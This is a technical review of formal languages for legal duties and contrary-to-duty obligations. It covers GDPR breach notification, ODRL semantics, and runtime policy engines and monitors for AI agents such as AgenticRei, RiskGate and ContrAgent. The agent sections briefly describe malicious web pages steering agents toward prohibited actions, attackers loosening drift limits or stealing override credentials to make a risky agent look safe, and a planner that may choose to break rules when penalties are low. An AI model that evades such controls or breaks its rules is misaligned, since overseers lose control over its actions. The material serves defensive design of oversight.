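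| `reasons` | observe | by causing it, the enforcer could meet N2 with reasons nobody gave |

All four shortcuts would satisfy the formulas but defeat the purpose of the law, so Hublet and colleagues require more than enforceability. The specification must also be faithful to the law, the system must be able to carry out the commands, and both technical and legal experts must be able to understand the formulas. Their tool WhyEnf can check only enforceability, so people have to check the rest.

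As long as the system is running and can send the notice, these choices let the enforcer guarantee N1 but not N2. Suppose a controller records on the first day that a breach is harmless, learns on the fifth day that this was wrong, and notifies the authority without giving reasons. N1 is met because the first assessment came in time, but N2 is violated. A monitor should report this case to a person, since blocking the notice would only add to the delay.

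Hublet and colleagues prefer *transparent* enforcement, in which the enforcer intervenes only when the system would otherwise violate the policy. This is clearly right for consent, because it does not interfere with lawful uses. For N1, however, the enforcer would wait until the last possible moment before hour 72. A notice sent then meets the 72-hour limit but may not meet the duty to notify without undue delay, and a failed connection would make it late. It seems better for the enforcer to remind a person after a day or two and to cause the notice some hours before the deadline.

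The notice must also contain useful information, but Article 33 allows information in phases, so an enforcer could send a short first notice from a template and leave the details to the staff. The Commission's proposal would make this easier because it includes a common reporting template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Where notices go might also change. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the governments want a national entry point for reports in each member state, whereas the Commission had proposed a single European one.

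There is some evidence that such tools can cope with real systems. Hublet and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Arfelt, Basin and Debois monitored industrial logs for compliance with people's rights under the GDPR, and a 2023 paper in which Hublet, Basin and Krstić enforced a similar set of GDPR provisions in web applications. In another study, Basin, Krstić and others monitored several million log entries of the Internet Computer, a distributed computing platform, against policies with more than 1,000 binary operators. Those policies came from the platform's engineers, not from a statute, and the monitoring detected violations but did not prevent them. The 2024 paper itself gives no running times and does not cover Article 33.

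### Errors in an encoding of the whole regulation

Livio Robaldo, Cesare Bartolini and colleagues built DAPRECO, a knowledge base intended to formalise most of the GDPR. It represents the regulation in LegalRuleML, and its rules use *reified input/output logic*. "Reified" means that each action or state has its own name, which other parts of a rule can refer to. Hublet and colleagues call DAPRECO the most comprehensive formal specification of the GDPR to date. They used a program to convert its 966 formulas into MFOTL, then closely examined the formulas for seven articles.

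Hublet and colleagues' main example is Article 7(1), under which a controller that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. The converted formula imposes this duty only if the consent and the processing happen at the same time-point. If a customer consents to a newsletter in January and the shop uses her address in March, the formula doesn't require the shop to demonstrate anything. Hublet and colleagues correct this by putting ONCE in front of the consent. They also change the formula's vocabulary, because it described processing as "based on" a purpose, whereas the law refers to processing based on consent.

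DAPRECO's creators had used this same article to show how legal experts could validate their formulas. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed the errors because nobody had documented what the predicates meant and the logic's treatment of time was too complicated. Part of the problem may lie in the conversion, though, because some of DAPRECO's notation had no formal semantics and Hublet and colleagues had to reconstruct its meaning from descriptions in earlier papers.

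The corrected formula by Hublet and colleagues doesn't seem right either. It requires the customer to have given her consent to the *processor*, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. But a customer who signs up for a newsletter consents to the shop's use of her address, and may never have heard of the company that sends the emails. The formula also requires the shop to appoint this company at the same time-point at which the company processes the data, the same mistake that they had used ONCE to fix for consent. It also declares two variables that it never uses, a fault they had found in DAPRECO. They acknowledge that no legal experts took part in the case study, and they want legal and technical experts to work on the next version.

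WhyEnf confirmed that the corrected formula is transparently enforceable, because the enforcer can prevent processing whenever the controller can't demonstrate consent. That result was correct, but the check didn't reveal these mistakes, because a wrong rule can also be enforceable.

### An audit language with contrary-to-duty obligations

MFOTL has no operator for what a party owes after a violation, so N1 and N2 are separate formulas and only the modeller knows that they belong together. FLAVOR, an audit language from 2011, has one. In *FLAVOR*, Thion and Le Métayer chose to check logs afterwards instead of preventing violations because, they argue, a system can't fully control its users and breaking a rule is sometimes justified, for example when a doctor without permission needs a patient's record in an emergency.

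FLAVOR's basic obligation is ⊕⟨p, d⟩, meaning that event p must happen before event d. A deadline in clock time becomes "any event with a timestamp after the deadline", so in log 3 the backup at hour 90 would again reveal the violation. The matching prohibition, ⊖⟨p, d⟩, means that p must not happen before d. A trigger can create an obligation once or every time it occurs, and the obligation can take values from the trigger. In one example, each piece of personal data has its own retention period, chosen by the person the data is about, and collecting the data creates a duty to delete it within that period.

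A further operator joins a duty to what the bearer owes after violating it. With `else` for this operator, the duty that arises when a controller becomes aware of breach b at time T is:

`⊕⟨notify(b), any event after T + 72⟩ else ⊕⟨notify(b) with reasons, no deadline⟩`

The audit program goes through the log until it can decide the first obligation. If the bearer has violated it, the program evaluates the second from that point on. The verdict is "satisfied", "breached" or "pending". For the three logs it would be:

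| Log | First obligation | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1: notice at hour 60 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2: notice with reasons at hour 80 | breached | satisfied |
| 3: no notice | breached | pending |

Logs 1 and 2 get the same verdict for the whole rule, so FLAVOR doesn't distinguish strong from weak compliance unless the auditor also checks the first obligation separately. The verdict for log 3 is "pending" although the controller missed its deadline, and it stays pending as long as the controller is silent. The second obligation has no deadline, so no log can breach it, and therefore none can breach the whole rule. A late notice without reasons would also leave the rule pending.

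Thion and Le Métayer found the same fault in a business agreement. Like the invoice clause in Lam and Hashmi's contract, it sets no deadline for the last, increased payment. They suggest adding one, such as half the original period. Finding such faults is a good reason to write a contract in FLAVOR before signing it. For Article 33, the missing deadline would have to come from the controller's own policy. An auditor should check the first obligation separately in any case.

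The audit program is about 400 lines of Haskell. When an obligation is pending, the program can also report how much of the old log is no longer needed for later audits, so that the organisation can archive it. Thion and Le Métayer don't address how well the method works on large logs. They mention breach notices as a use for their language because a European directive had recently required telecommunications companies to send them.

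### Awareness, risk and other judgements

All of these encodings depend on someone recording the right events, and several of the events in Article 33 are matters of judgement. The most important is `aware`, because the deadline runs from it. Suppose a program flags an unusual download on Friday night, an analyst looks at it on Monday, and on Wednesday she concludes that someone has stolen customer data. The controller could have become aware at any of these times, and whether a notice on Thursday is on time depends on which one is chosen. No formula can settle this, so a controller that is slow to record `aware` will appear to meet the deadline even if its notice was late.

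Processors make it even less certain when the controller's time limit starts. A processor such as a hosting company must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", but Article 33 doesn't set a number of hours. A monitor can therefore measure how long the company took, but it can't determine whether that was too long unless the company's contract with the controller sets a limit.

Risk is also a matter of judgement. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* notes that the proposed extra day would give controllers more time to gather information, assess the breach and decide whether they have to report it. The data protection authorities also support common lists of circumstances that require a notice, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Such lists could turn part of the assessment into ordinary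 rules. For example, a rule could derive high risk whenever a leak includes unencrypted medical records. A person would still have to assess unlisted cases and decide whether notice within 72 hours was feasible and whether the reasons for a delay were good enough.

A log can at least record when people made these judgements. Article 33 already requires controllers to document every breach, including those they don't report, so that the authority can verify compliance. A controller could also log every security alert and require someone to confirm it as a breach or dismiss it within 24 hours. In the example, the analyst would then have had until Saturday night, and a monitor could have reported the unanswered alert four days before she reached her conclusion.

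## Duties, consequences and remedies in ODRL

Most of the languages described so far come from research groups, but the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a published standard that organisations use to state what others may do with their data. It began as a language for managing rights in digital media, such as songs and films. In 2018 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, made version 2.2 a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard. According to *Upcoming*, W3C's announcement of a 2026 workshop, ODRL has since become more widely used in finance, digital media and *data spaces*, where organisations exchange datasets under agreed rules.

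In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a policy is a group of rules. Each rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty, and concerns an action such as playing or deleting. A rule can also name an *asset*, such as a song or dataset, an *assigner* who issues the rule and an *assignee* who receives it. The assignee of a duty is the party who must perform it. A *constraint* limits the rule as a whole, for example to a certain period. A *refinement* narrows the action, the asset or the party, for example by limiting printing to at most 1,200 dots per inch.

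### Four roles for one class

ODRL has a single class, Duty, for everything a party must do. The role of a particular duty depends on the property that links it to the rest of the policy:

| Role | Property | Example from W3C |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | `obligation`, on the policy | pay €500 |
| Condition | `duty`, on a permission | pay €5 before playing a song |
| Consequence | `consequence`, on an obligation or a condition | accept tracking after distributing data without naming the source |
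| Remedy | `remedy`, on a prohibition | anonymise a dataset after indexing it without permission |

A condition on a permission binds only people who want to use that permission. For example, if permission to play a song requires paying €5, someone who never plays the song never owes the €5. Consequences and remedies are both contrary-to-duty obligations, which means they apply only when another rule has been violated.

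Suppose a hospital shares patient data with a laboratory. The lab may use the data but must delete them by 31 March 2027, and it owes the hospital €500 if it doesn't. With shortened identifiers, the policy is:

```
{ "@type": "Agreement",
  "assigner": "hospital",
  "assignee": "lab",
  "permission": [{ "action": "use", "target": "patientData" }],
  "obligation": [{
    "action": "delete",
    "target": "patientData",
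    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "dateTime",
      "operator": "lteq",
      "rightOperand": "2027-03-31" }],
    "consequence": [{
      "action": [{
        "rdf:value": "compensate",
        "refinement": [{
          "leftOperand": "payAmount",
          "operator": "eq",
          "rightOperand": "500.00",
          "unit": "Euro" }] }],
      "compensatedParty": "hospital" }] }] }
```

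The operator `lteq` means "less than or equal to", so the constraint sets the deadline. W3C's example of a deletion duty has no date, so nobody could tell when the bearer had failed to fulfil it. The explanation of that example also has the assigner pay for the failure, which is probably a slip, because W3C's definitions require the assignee to fulfil a duty.

### What the lab owes after the deadline

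W3C states that a bearer who does not fulfil an obligation must fulfil both the original obligation and the consequence. The lab therefore cannot keep the data by paying €500. In Formal Contract Language (FCL) terms, the deletion duty is perdurant and has a reparation.

After 31 March, the duty to delete by that date can no longer be met. In a note that uses the example of a $100 fine for providing data late, W3C says implementations should offer some way to make the original duty satisfiable again, such as relaxing the date. But the document's notes are not binding, and this one doesn't specify a method, so two programs could both follow the standard and disagree about whether a late deletion counts.

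W3C also states that neither a consequence nor a remedy can have a consequence of its own, so a chain of reparations in ODRL has at most two levels. If the lab neither deletes the data nor pays, the policy adds no further duty. The invoice clause in Lam and Hashmi's contract has two successive increases, so it needs one more level than ODRL allows.

If a duty has several consequences, a bearer who violates it owes all of them together. The same contract's clause on damaged goods takes two rules in FCL and would need only one in ODRL, but the supplier would still owe the replacement as well as the refund and the penalty.

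Once the lab has deleted the data late and paid, its obligation is "fulfilled", just as if it had deleted the data on time. A prohibition also returns to "not infringed" after the remedy. A program that distinguishes strong from weak compliance therefore has to keep its own record of violations.

### Why evaluation stayed unclear

The W3C standard refers to an *ODRL Evaluator*, a system that determines whether the parties have complied with a policy's rules, but describes the meaning of the rules only in English. Pucella and Weissman (2006), in *A Formal Foundation for ODRL*, had already criticised an early version of ODRL for lacking a formal semantics. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues point out in *Formal Semantics and Foundational Grounding for Comparable ODRL Policies in Dataspace* that the standard sets conformance requirements for policies but not for the programs that process them.

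The ODRL specification states in one place that a permission applies if the assignee has fulfilled all the duties attached to it, and in another that the assignee must have agreed to fulfil them. In July 2024 Joshua Cornejo raised the difference on the ODRL mailing list, using the example of a hotel guest who rents a film for €5 and pays at the end of his stay. Under the first wording, the guest may not watch the film until he has paid. Cornejo asked whether "committed" would be a better word than "fulfilled".

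In *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, a paper for the July 2026 workshop, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth give the example of a norm that allows an organisation to collect personal data but requires it to delete the data within one month. If the deletion is a condition of the permission, it has to come before the collection, which makes no sense. The lab's policy avoids this problem with a free-standing obligation, but only because its date is fixed in advance. A deadline of one month after collection would need an event to start the clock, as becoming aware of a breach does in the GDPR formulas.

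### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Bonatti, Fornara and Harth presented *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* at the OPAL workshop in June 2025. They evaluate a policy on a trace of states, each with a time, a set of events and the current values of various properties. An obligation is fulfilled if some state contains a suitable action. A condition on a permission must be fulfilled no later than the permitted action. After someone infringes a prohibition, the trace is non-compliant until every remedy has been performed.

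In *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, Salas, Pareti and colleagues (September 2025) instead turn each policy into a database query that searches a table of events for violations. They also define consequences in full. The lab complies if it deletes the data by the deadline, or deletes them late and pays at or after the deadline. The query recognises a late deletion by ignoring the date limit. W3C asks for this kind of mechanism in its note.

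A W3C community group is working on a third proposal, a draft report that describes the evaluator's behaviour in words and examples. It gives each rule an *activation state* (active or inactive). An obligation, condition or prohibition also has a *deontic state*, such as fulfilled, violated or not-set. Fornara (2026), who co-chairs the group and coordinates its work on semantics, presented this approach at a tutorial in May, in *Introduction to the formal semantics of ODRL policies*. The evaluator receives the policy, a list of past actions with their times, and a request to evaluate a particular action. An optional setting determines whether actions that the policy doesn't mention are permitted or forbidden. The evaluator then produces an evaluation report. The draft's examples show the state of each rule, but its section on the evaluation report is still unwritten.

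### Where they disagree

The proposals differ on what a constraint on a condition means. In one of the draft's examples, Billie may play a song if he pays €5, and the payment has the constraint "on Sundays". The constraint could apply to the day he plays the song or the day he pays:

| What Billie does | W3C draft | Bonatti and colleagues, 2025 | Salas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on Tuesday, has never paid | permitted | not permitted | not permitted |
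| Plays on Sunday, paid on a Wednesday | permitted | not permitted | not permitted |
| Plays on Tuesday, paid on a Sunday | permitted | permitted | permitted |

In the draft, the song is free on every day but Sunday. In the other two proposals, Billie must always have paid, and the payment must have been on a Sunday. When Bonatti and colleagues restated their definition in 2026, they applied the constraint to the playing rather than to the payment, as in the original formula. They still require every condition to be fulfilled, so the restated version would let Billie play the song only on Sundays.

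A second disagreement is about who must act. If a duty has several assignees, Bonatti and colleagues require them to act jointly, as in approving a contract. Salas and colleagues require only one of them to act, which is also easier to check because a complete list of assignees may not exist. The W3C draft allows someone other than Billie to pay for the song, since a company may pay for its employees. But under the 2018 standard, a condition that names no parties has the same parties as its permission, so Billie himself owes the €5. The draft is explicitly subordinate to the standard, so one of them should change to match the other.

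The act that fulfils a duty may need permission. Salas and colleagues require the policy to permit that act explicitly. Bonatti and colleagues treat any act that a policy requires as permitted by that policy, though they call this a temporary solution. Even then, a bank's policy could block a payment that a music company's policy requires.

Both proposals also let one act count many times. As Bonatti and colleagues point out, a single payment permits any number of plays, which suits registration on a website but not pay-per-view. Likewise, someone who infringes a prohibition three times can repair all three by performing the remedy once afterwards. This is harmless if the remedy is to anonymise a dataset, but wrong if it is a fine for each infringement.

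### The deletion policy under each proposal

The differences matter more for the lab's deadline. The table assumes that the policy permits both deletion and payment, and that the evaluator judges each log on its last day. Bonatti and colleagues did not write out a definition of consequences but suggested modelling them like remedies, so two of their verdicts depend on that analogy.

| Log | Fornara | Bonatti and colleagues, 2025 | Salas and colleagues |
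|---|---|---|---|
| Ends on 1 February, data not deleted | not compliant | not compliant | not compliant |
| Lab deletes on 20 March | compliant | compliant | compliant |
| Lab deletes on 10 April, pays on 12 April | compliant | compliant, by analogy | compliant |
| Lab pays on 12 April, never deletes | compliant | compliant, by analogy | not compliant |
| Lab neither deletes nor pays by 1 May | compliant | not compliant | not compliant |

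All three get the first log wrong, because the lab still has two months to delete the data. Their definitions of compliance require the log to already contain the action that fulfils the duty, and they have no separate verdict for pending duties. Bonatti and colleagues also define a correct access control program as one that grants a request exactly when the trace, with the requested action added, complies with the policy. If the lab asks to use the data on 1 February, such a program has to refuse because the lab hasn't deleted them yet, so the lab could use the data only after deleting them. A "pending" verdict, like the one Regorous has, would solve this.

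The analogy with remedies fails in the fourth log because the lab can still delete the data, and W3C requires it to do so as well as pay. A remedy can restore compliance on its own because nobody can undo the forbidden act.

Fornara's results for the last two logs come from treating the deadline as a condition for the obligation to be active. After 31 March the constraint is false, so the obligation is inactive, and only active obligations count towards compliance. Missing the deadline therefore ends the duty without a violation. The lab could then keep using the data, since its permission has no end date. Before the deadline, an unfulfilled obligation is "not-set". In the draft's worked example, which has no date, a debt of €500 likewise stays "not-set" as long as it is unpaid.

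Fornara acknowledges part of the problem, saying that ODRL needs a notion of deadline for duties that fall due after a permitted action. She also proposes separate classes for obligations and conditions. Both changes seem necessary. Until they are made, the semantics by Salas and colleagues best fits W3C's rule on consequences, provided the program waits until the deadline to check the obligation.

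Salas and colleagues also compare policies before any data is exchanged. In their simpler version of ODRL, which has no consequences, a request conflicts with an offer if it would allow something the offer does not, or if it does not accept all of the offer's obligations. If the hospital requires deletion by 31 March, a lab's promise to delete by 15 March does not conflict, because deleting by 15 March also meets the hospital's deadline. A promise to delete by 30 April conflicts with the offer.

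### Maintenance duties and the authority to declare a violation

Mustafa, Lange and colleagues (2026) find in *What Does ODRL Mean?* that ODRL's formal semantics covers only achievement obligations. All three proposals have this limit because each looks for a single action that fulfils the obligation. Suppose the lab must also keep the data encrypted until it deletes them. Under these proposals, encrypting the data once would fulfil this duty, even if the lab removed the encryption the next day.

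For a maintenance duty, the policy would need to specify when the duty begins and ends, and the evaluator would have to check every state in that period. This seems a modest change to the semantics of Bonatti and colleagues, because their states already record the values of properties. The definition would require "encrypted" to be true in every state of the period instead of an action in one of them. The approach of Salas and colleagues would need more work, because their table lists actions, and the evaluator would have to infer from them whether the data were encrypted at a given time.

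A drafter can sometimes avoid the problem by writing the duty as a prohibition, such as a ban on decrypting the data. This doesn't help when the bearer can breach the duty without acting. For example, if the lab must keep its security certificate valid, it breaches the duty when the certificate expires.

Mustafa and colleagues' second finding is that ODRL doesn't specify who has the power to declare a violation, although existing evaluators produce verdicts. Suppose the lab's log shows a deletion on 30 March, but the hospital has no proof of it. If each runs its own evaluator on its own records, they will disagree about whether the lab owes €500. Mustafa and colleagues propose making the authority explicit as a pair of legal positions. One party holds a *power* to change the other's legal position, and the other has a corresponding *subjection*. Symboleo's powers have a similar structure,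 but they let a party change obligations, not rule on whether one was broken.

This would settle whose verdict counts, but the verdict could still be wrong. If the hospital alone had the power, it could declare a violation to collect the €500, so the policy would also need a way for the lab to contest the declaration or a neutral party to make it. Mustafa and colleagues verified their axioms with Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker, and tested them on 39 problems with three automatic reasoning programs. This is good evidence that the theory is consistent, but not that the parties to real agreements understand ODRL this way.

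ODRL's developers don't seem to have answered the analysis directly. Cornejo posted it on 28 June 2026, and his message is the last in that month's archive, W3C's *public-odrl@w3.org from June 2026* (2026). The July paper by Bonatti and colleagues on open issues doesn't cite it. At the workshop where they presented that paper, the group's other co-chair, Renato Iannella, called the original information model "sound and robust" in *A future path for ODRL* (2026), but said it needs more alongside it. In a paper for the same workshop, Mustafa and colleagues offered to contribute their work to the group's draft.

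Any changes would probably come in the next version. W3C's January minutes (2026) mention a roadmap for ODRL 3 as a new Recommendation. According to the June minutes, *Meeting* (W3C, 2026), the plan was for a new working group to first meet in late October 2026.

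## Policy and contract languages built for AI agents

ODRL lets a policy attach duties to permissions, but it is a format for publishing terms and doesn't control what an agent does. In 2026 several groups proposed languages whose rules a program can apply to each of an AI agent's actions while the agent works. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents the one closest to deontic logic. Its system, AgenticRei, uses the older policy language Rei, which has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and *dispensations*. A dispensation releases the bearer from an obligation, so the bearer commits no violation by leaving it unfulfilled.

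### How AgenticRei judges an action

Suppose an agent wants to install a program on a company server. AgenticRei handles the request in three steps:

1. It intercepts the tool call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, here the agent, the installation and the server.
2. A policy engine outside the language model compares these with the rules and permits or prohibits the action. If no rule permits the action, or if the engine fails or takes too long, the answer is no.
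3. If the answer is yes, the installation goes ahead, and AgenticRei adds the text of any resulting duty to the result that the agent receives. Otherwise, the agent receives a message that the action would violate the policy.

Messages between agents go through the same steps. Because the language model has no part in the engine's decision, a malicious web page can trick the agent into attempting a prohibited action but can't change the decision. Fulfilling duties still depends on the model, because the agent has to read the added text and act on it.

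The engine can also use class hierarchies. For example, a ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results once someone declares them a subclass of it. If two rules conflict, a separate statement can give one priority over the other, much as in defeasible logic.

On a single server, with the engine running locally, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including the time to look up any duty. Evaluating the rules took less than 1 millisecond, and communication between the programs took most of the rest. Joshi and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and don't report how many rules or requests they involved.

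### A notice after an installation

In the first example with a duty, an agent that installs software must notify the chief information security officer (CISO). In simplified notation, the rules are:

```
Obligation NotifyCISO
  actor: any agent    action: notify    owed to: CISO
  comment: "Notify CISO of software installation"

Permission InstallSoftware
  actor: any agent    action: install   condition: managed host
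  provision: NotifyCISO
```

The property `provision` attaches the duty to the permission, so the duty arises when the engine permits an installation. The rules contain no deadline. A separate program, the `ObligationManager`, registers the duty with a deadline. If the agent hasn't fulfilled the duty by then, the program runs an *escalation callback*, a function that could, for example, alert a manager.

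The callback puts the consequences of a failure in ordinary program code, so the policy engine can't reason about them. In Formal Contract Language, the rule could instead continue with ⊗ and a second formal duty, such as removing the software. Other rules could then refer to that duty, and a checker could determine whether the agent had repaired the violation.

The rules also don't connect the notice to a particular installation. If an agent installs three programs and sends one notice, the `ObligationManager` needs another way to identify which duty the notice discharges. Joshi and colleagues write that the agent may install the software only if it accepts the duty, but none of the three steps has the agent accept it. The agent first learns of the duty from the result, after the software is already on the server.

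More seriously, the agent may be unable to send the notice, because AgenticRei intercepts that action too. The printed policy permits only installations and forbids everything it doesn't explicitly permit. The engine would therefore refuse the notice unless another policy permits it or the engine treats every obligatory action as permitted, as Bonatti and colleagues' temporary rule for ODRL does. The paper mentions neither possibility.

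### A payment report and its waiver

A longer example concerns an agent that makes payments. It may not make a high-value payment on its own, but it may do so with a treasury officer's approval. For payments above a reporting threshold, it must file a Currency Transaction Report with FinCEN, the US authority that receives such reports. If the other party is an "exempt person" under the regulations, the agent need not file. In shortened form, the rules are:

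```
Prohibition    pay, if the transaction is high-value
Permission     pay, if the treasury has approved    provision: file report
Obligation     file report with FinCEN              comment: "within 15 days"
Dispensation   file report, if exempt person
Priorities     permission over prohibition
               dispensation over obligation
```

Unlike Lam and Hashmi's encoding of the surcharge exemption, the dispensation removes the bank's duty to file a report without forbidding it to file one. Joshi and colleagues also say the treasury's approval provides a dispensation, but in their rules the approval is a permission that overrides a prohibition.

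The 15-day limit appears only in a comment, which the engine ignores, so changing 15 to 50 would not affect any decision. For the deadline to take effect, someone has to give the same number to the `ObligationManager`, and a later change to the limit in law would then require two edits.

The printed rules also differ from the explanation in several cases. The table is based on the assumption that high-value payments exceed the reporting threshold and small ones don't.

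| Payment | Apparent intention | Printed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no approval | agent may pay | agent may not pay |
| High-value, no approval | agent may not pay | agent may not pay |
| Small, approved | agent may pay | agent may pay, owes a report |
| High-value, approved | agent may pay, owes a report | agent may pay, owes a report |
| High-value, approved, exempt customer | agent may pay | unclear whether it owes a report |

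The only permission in the policy requires the treasury's approval, so an agent without approval can't pay even a small bill. The permission also doesn't depend on the amount, so every approved payment creates a duty to report. A separate permission for ordinary payments and a class of reportable transactions would fix both problems.

The result in the last row depends on what one variable stands for. The dispensation applies if it stands for an exempt person, but the prohibition uses the same variable for the transaction, and no rule identifies the exempt person as the customer in this payment. If the variable always stands for the resource in the request, the engine checks whether the payment is an exempt person, so the dispensation never applies. If it can stand for anything in the database, a single exempt customer is enough to waive the report for everyone. A checker that ran a few such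 cases through the engine would probably have found these faults, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks tools for checking a policy before use.

### Recording a duty and discharging it

AgenticRei records each duty before the agent receives the result of its action. It can't guarantee that the agent then carries out the duty, and Joshi and colleagues leave this to deadline tracking and later audits. Their timing results show that the system can issue duties quickly, but they didn't test how often agents that receive the text of a duty go on to send the notice or file the report.

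An overdue duty also doesn't seem to affect later decisions. The engine's database contains stable rules and no history of the agent's session, so an agent with ten overdue notices gets the same answer to its eleventh request to install software as to its first. A company that wanted to stop such an agent would have to program the callback to do so.

The system also needs evidence that each duty was performed. Joshi and colleagues plan to use signed electronic certificates, such as a receipt from FinCEN, and store them in the same database as the duties. An auditor could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt. A receipt could be missing only because the lookup failed. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, distinguishes a lookup that fails from one that succeeds and finds nothing. If FinCEN's server doesn't respond on day 15, the program shouldn't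 treat that as proof that the agent never filed.

### The workaround in other policy engines

Joshi and colleagues call duties of this kind "structurally inexpressible" in policy engines that only allow or deny requests, citing the languages Rego and Cedar as examples. But they concede that a policy author can write a separate rule that checks whether an earlier event occurred, and then chain the rules by hand. For the installation policy, the extra rule could refuse any new installation if the agent installed something more than a day ago and hasn't notified the CISO.

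Unlike AgenticRei, this workaround gives the agent a reason to send the notice. But if the agent never tries to install anything again, the engine receives no request and doesn't detect the missing notice. AgenticRei would detect it, but only because the `ObligationManager` has a timer. That program is outside the policy language, and a company could run a similar one alongside Rego or Cedar.

XACML, an older standard for access rules, returns obligations together with a permission. Joshi and colleagues object that these obligations are instructions to the enforcing program and that XACML doesn't track what happens to them. The objection is fair, but Rei's own rules don't track what happens to obligations either.

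Rei adds a duty with a name, a bearer and a recipient, which other rules can refer to. With a dispensation, one rule can waive the report for exempt customers. With the workaround in Rego or Cedar, the policy author has to add the exemption to every rule that checks for a missing report. Duties can be expressed this way, but they are laborious to write.

### Recovery without looser limits

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) includes the response to failure in the contract. According to Song, such a contract consists of preconditions, invariants (conditions that must always hold), governance policies and recovery mechanisms. The paper defines satisfaction in terms of probability and limits how far an agent's behaviour may drift. Bhardwaj also built a program that enforces these contracts and tested it with several models.

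A probability is useful for judging an agent's general reliability, but less useful for checking individual duties. A bank that files 99% of 1,000 required reports has still committed ten violations, and it has to know which ones. Recovery also differs from reparation. Restarting a malfunctioning agent may restore its normal behaviour, but it doesn't repay the customer whose payment the agent lost.

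A recovery mechanism could also do harm if it relaxes the agent's limits. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue for monotonic restriction, the principle that automatic interventions should only ever tighten limits. Their system, RiskGate, measures how far an agent's recent behaviour has drifted from a reference pattern and calculates the remaining safety margin as (limit − drift) / limit. If the drift is 0.9, raising the limit from 1 to 2 increases the margin from 0.1 to 0.55, although the agent's behaviour has not changed. An attacker who can trigger such a change can therefore make a dangerous agent look safe. Emergency overrides carry the same risk if someone steals the credentials that control them.

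The argument is convincing for safety limits, but Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their system can't undo its own restrictions, so a person has to step in after a false alarm. They support the principle with two worked attack scenarios and leave measurements to later work.

Monotonic restriction also seems to conflict with reparations, because repairing a breach often requires an action that the agent wasn't allowed to take before. For example, an agent that has charged a customer twice needs permission to make a refund. The drafter can avoid the conflict by including a conditional permission from the start, such as "the agent may refund a payment if the log contains a double charge". The permission then takes effect after the breach without any change to the rules. It should limit the refund to the amount of the double charge, so that an agent can't gain wider powers by making mistakes.

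AOPL-P, another policy language, instead lets the agent weigh a breach against its benefits. Joshi and colleagues explain that each violation carries a penalty, and that a planner based on answer set programming may choose a plan that breaks a rule when enough is at stake. This is close to Governatori and Rotolo's view of sanctions, and it works only if somebody sets the penalties high enough.

### Temporal contracts over tool calls

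*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that expresses rules for agents in a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. Each step of a trace is one action by the agent, such as a tool call. A contract pairs an *assumption* about the agent's environment with a *guarantee* that the agent must meet. If the assumption fails permanently, for example because an authorisation service supplies invalid data, the result doesn't count as a violation by the agent.

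The duty to notify the CISO could take either of these forms:

- G(install → X notify): the agent's next action after an installation must be the notice.
- G(install → F notify): the agent must send the notice at some point before the session ends.

With the first formula, ContrAgent immediately prompts the agent for the notice and rejects any other action, so the agent can break the duty only by ending the session. With the second, the duty stays pending. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent never gives the notice.

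These formulas count actions and have no clock. ContrAgent's software can measure the time since an event, but Xiao and colleagues treat this as an extension outside their formal model. A session can also be much shorter than a deadline. If a payments agent makes a payment and ends its ten-minute session without filing the report, G(pay → F file) is violated, even though the agent has almost 15 days left to file.

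When an agent attempts a forbidden call, ContrAgent can block it, redirect it to a safe alternative or refer it to a person. All three prevent a breach. The contract has no separate part for what the agent must do after a breach, and a guarantee that has permanently failed can't recover. AgentSpec, which Xiao and colleagues compare with their system, combines a trigger and a condition with an enforcement action. This action can correct the agent's behaviour, but the system performs it, so it isn't an obligation that the agent can violate.

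ContrAgent also checks its contracts for conflicts by testing whether some trace satisfies all of them. This test can miss conflicts that arise only after a particular event. Suppose that immediately after an installation, one rule requires the agent to notify the CISO and another requires it to update the inventory. An agent that never installs anything satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict. After an installation, however, ContrAgent would reject the notice under the second rule and the update under the first. Fenech and colleagues' tool for the contract language CL explores what remains of the contract after each action and would find this conflict.

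### Tests of ContrAgent

In the main test, agents using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on customer-service tasks in seven domains, such as banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. Written procedures allowed some of the tasks and prohibited others. Xiao and colleagues compared four conditions:

| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Prohibited tasks blocked | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
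| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The percentages are averages over the seven domains. With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of prohibited tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate on allowed tasks fell from 90% to 68%, because the monitor can keep a weaker agent within the rules but can't make it more capable.

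The contracts came from the benchmark's own structured description of the procedures, so the results show how well ContrAgent enforces correct rules but provide little evidence of how well people or models can write them. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

In healthcare, the completion rate fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving messages about blocked calls, though it could have. An agent that ignores this kind of message might also ignore the text of a duty, which bears on the question that the AgenticRei paper leaves open.

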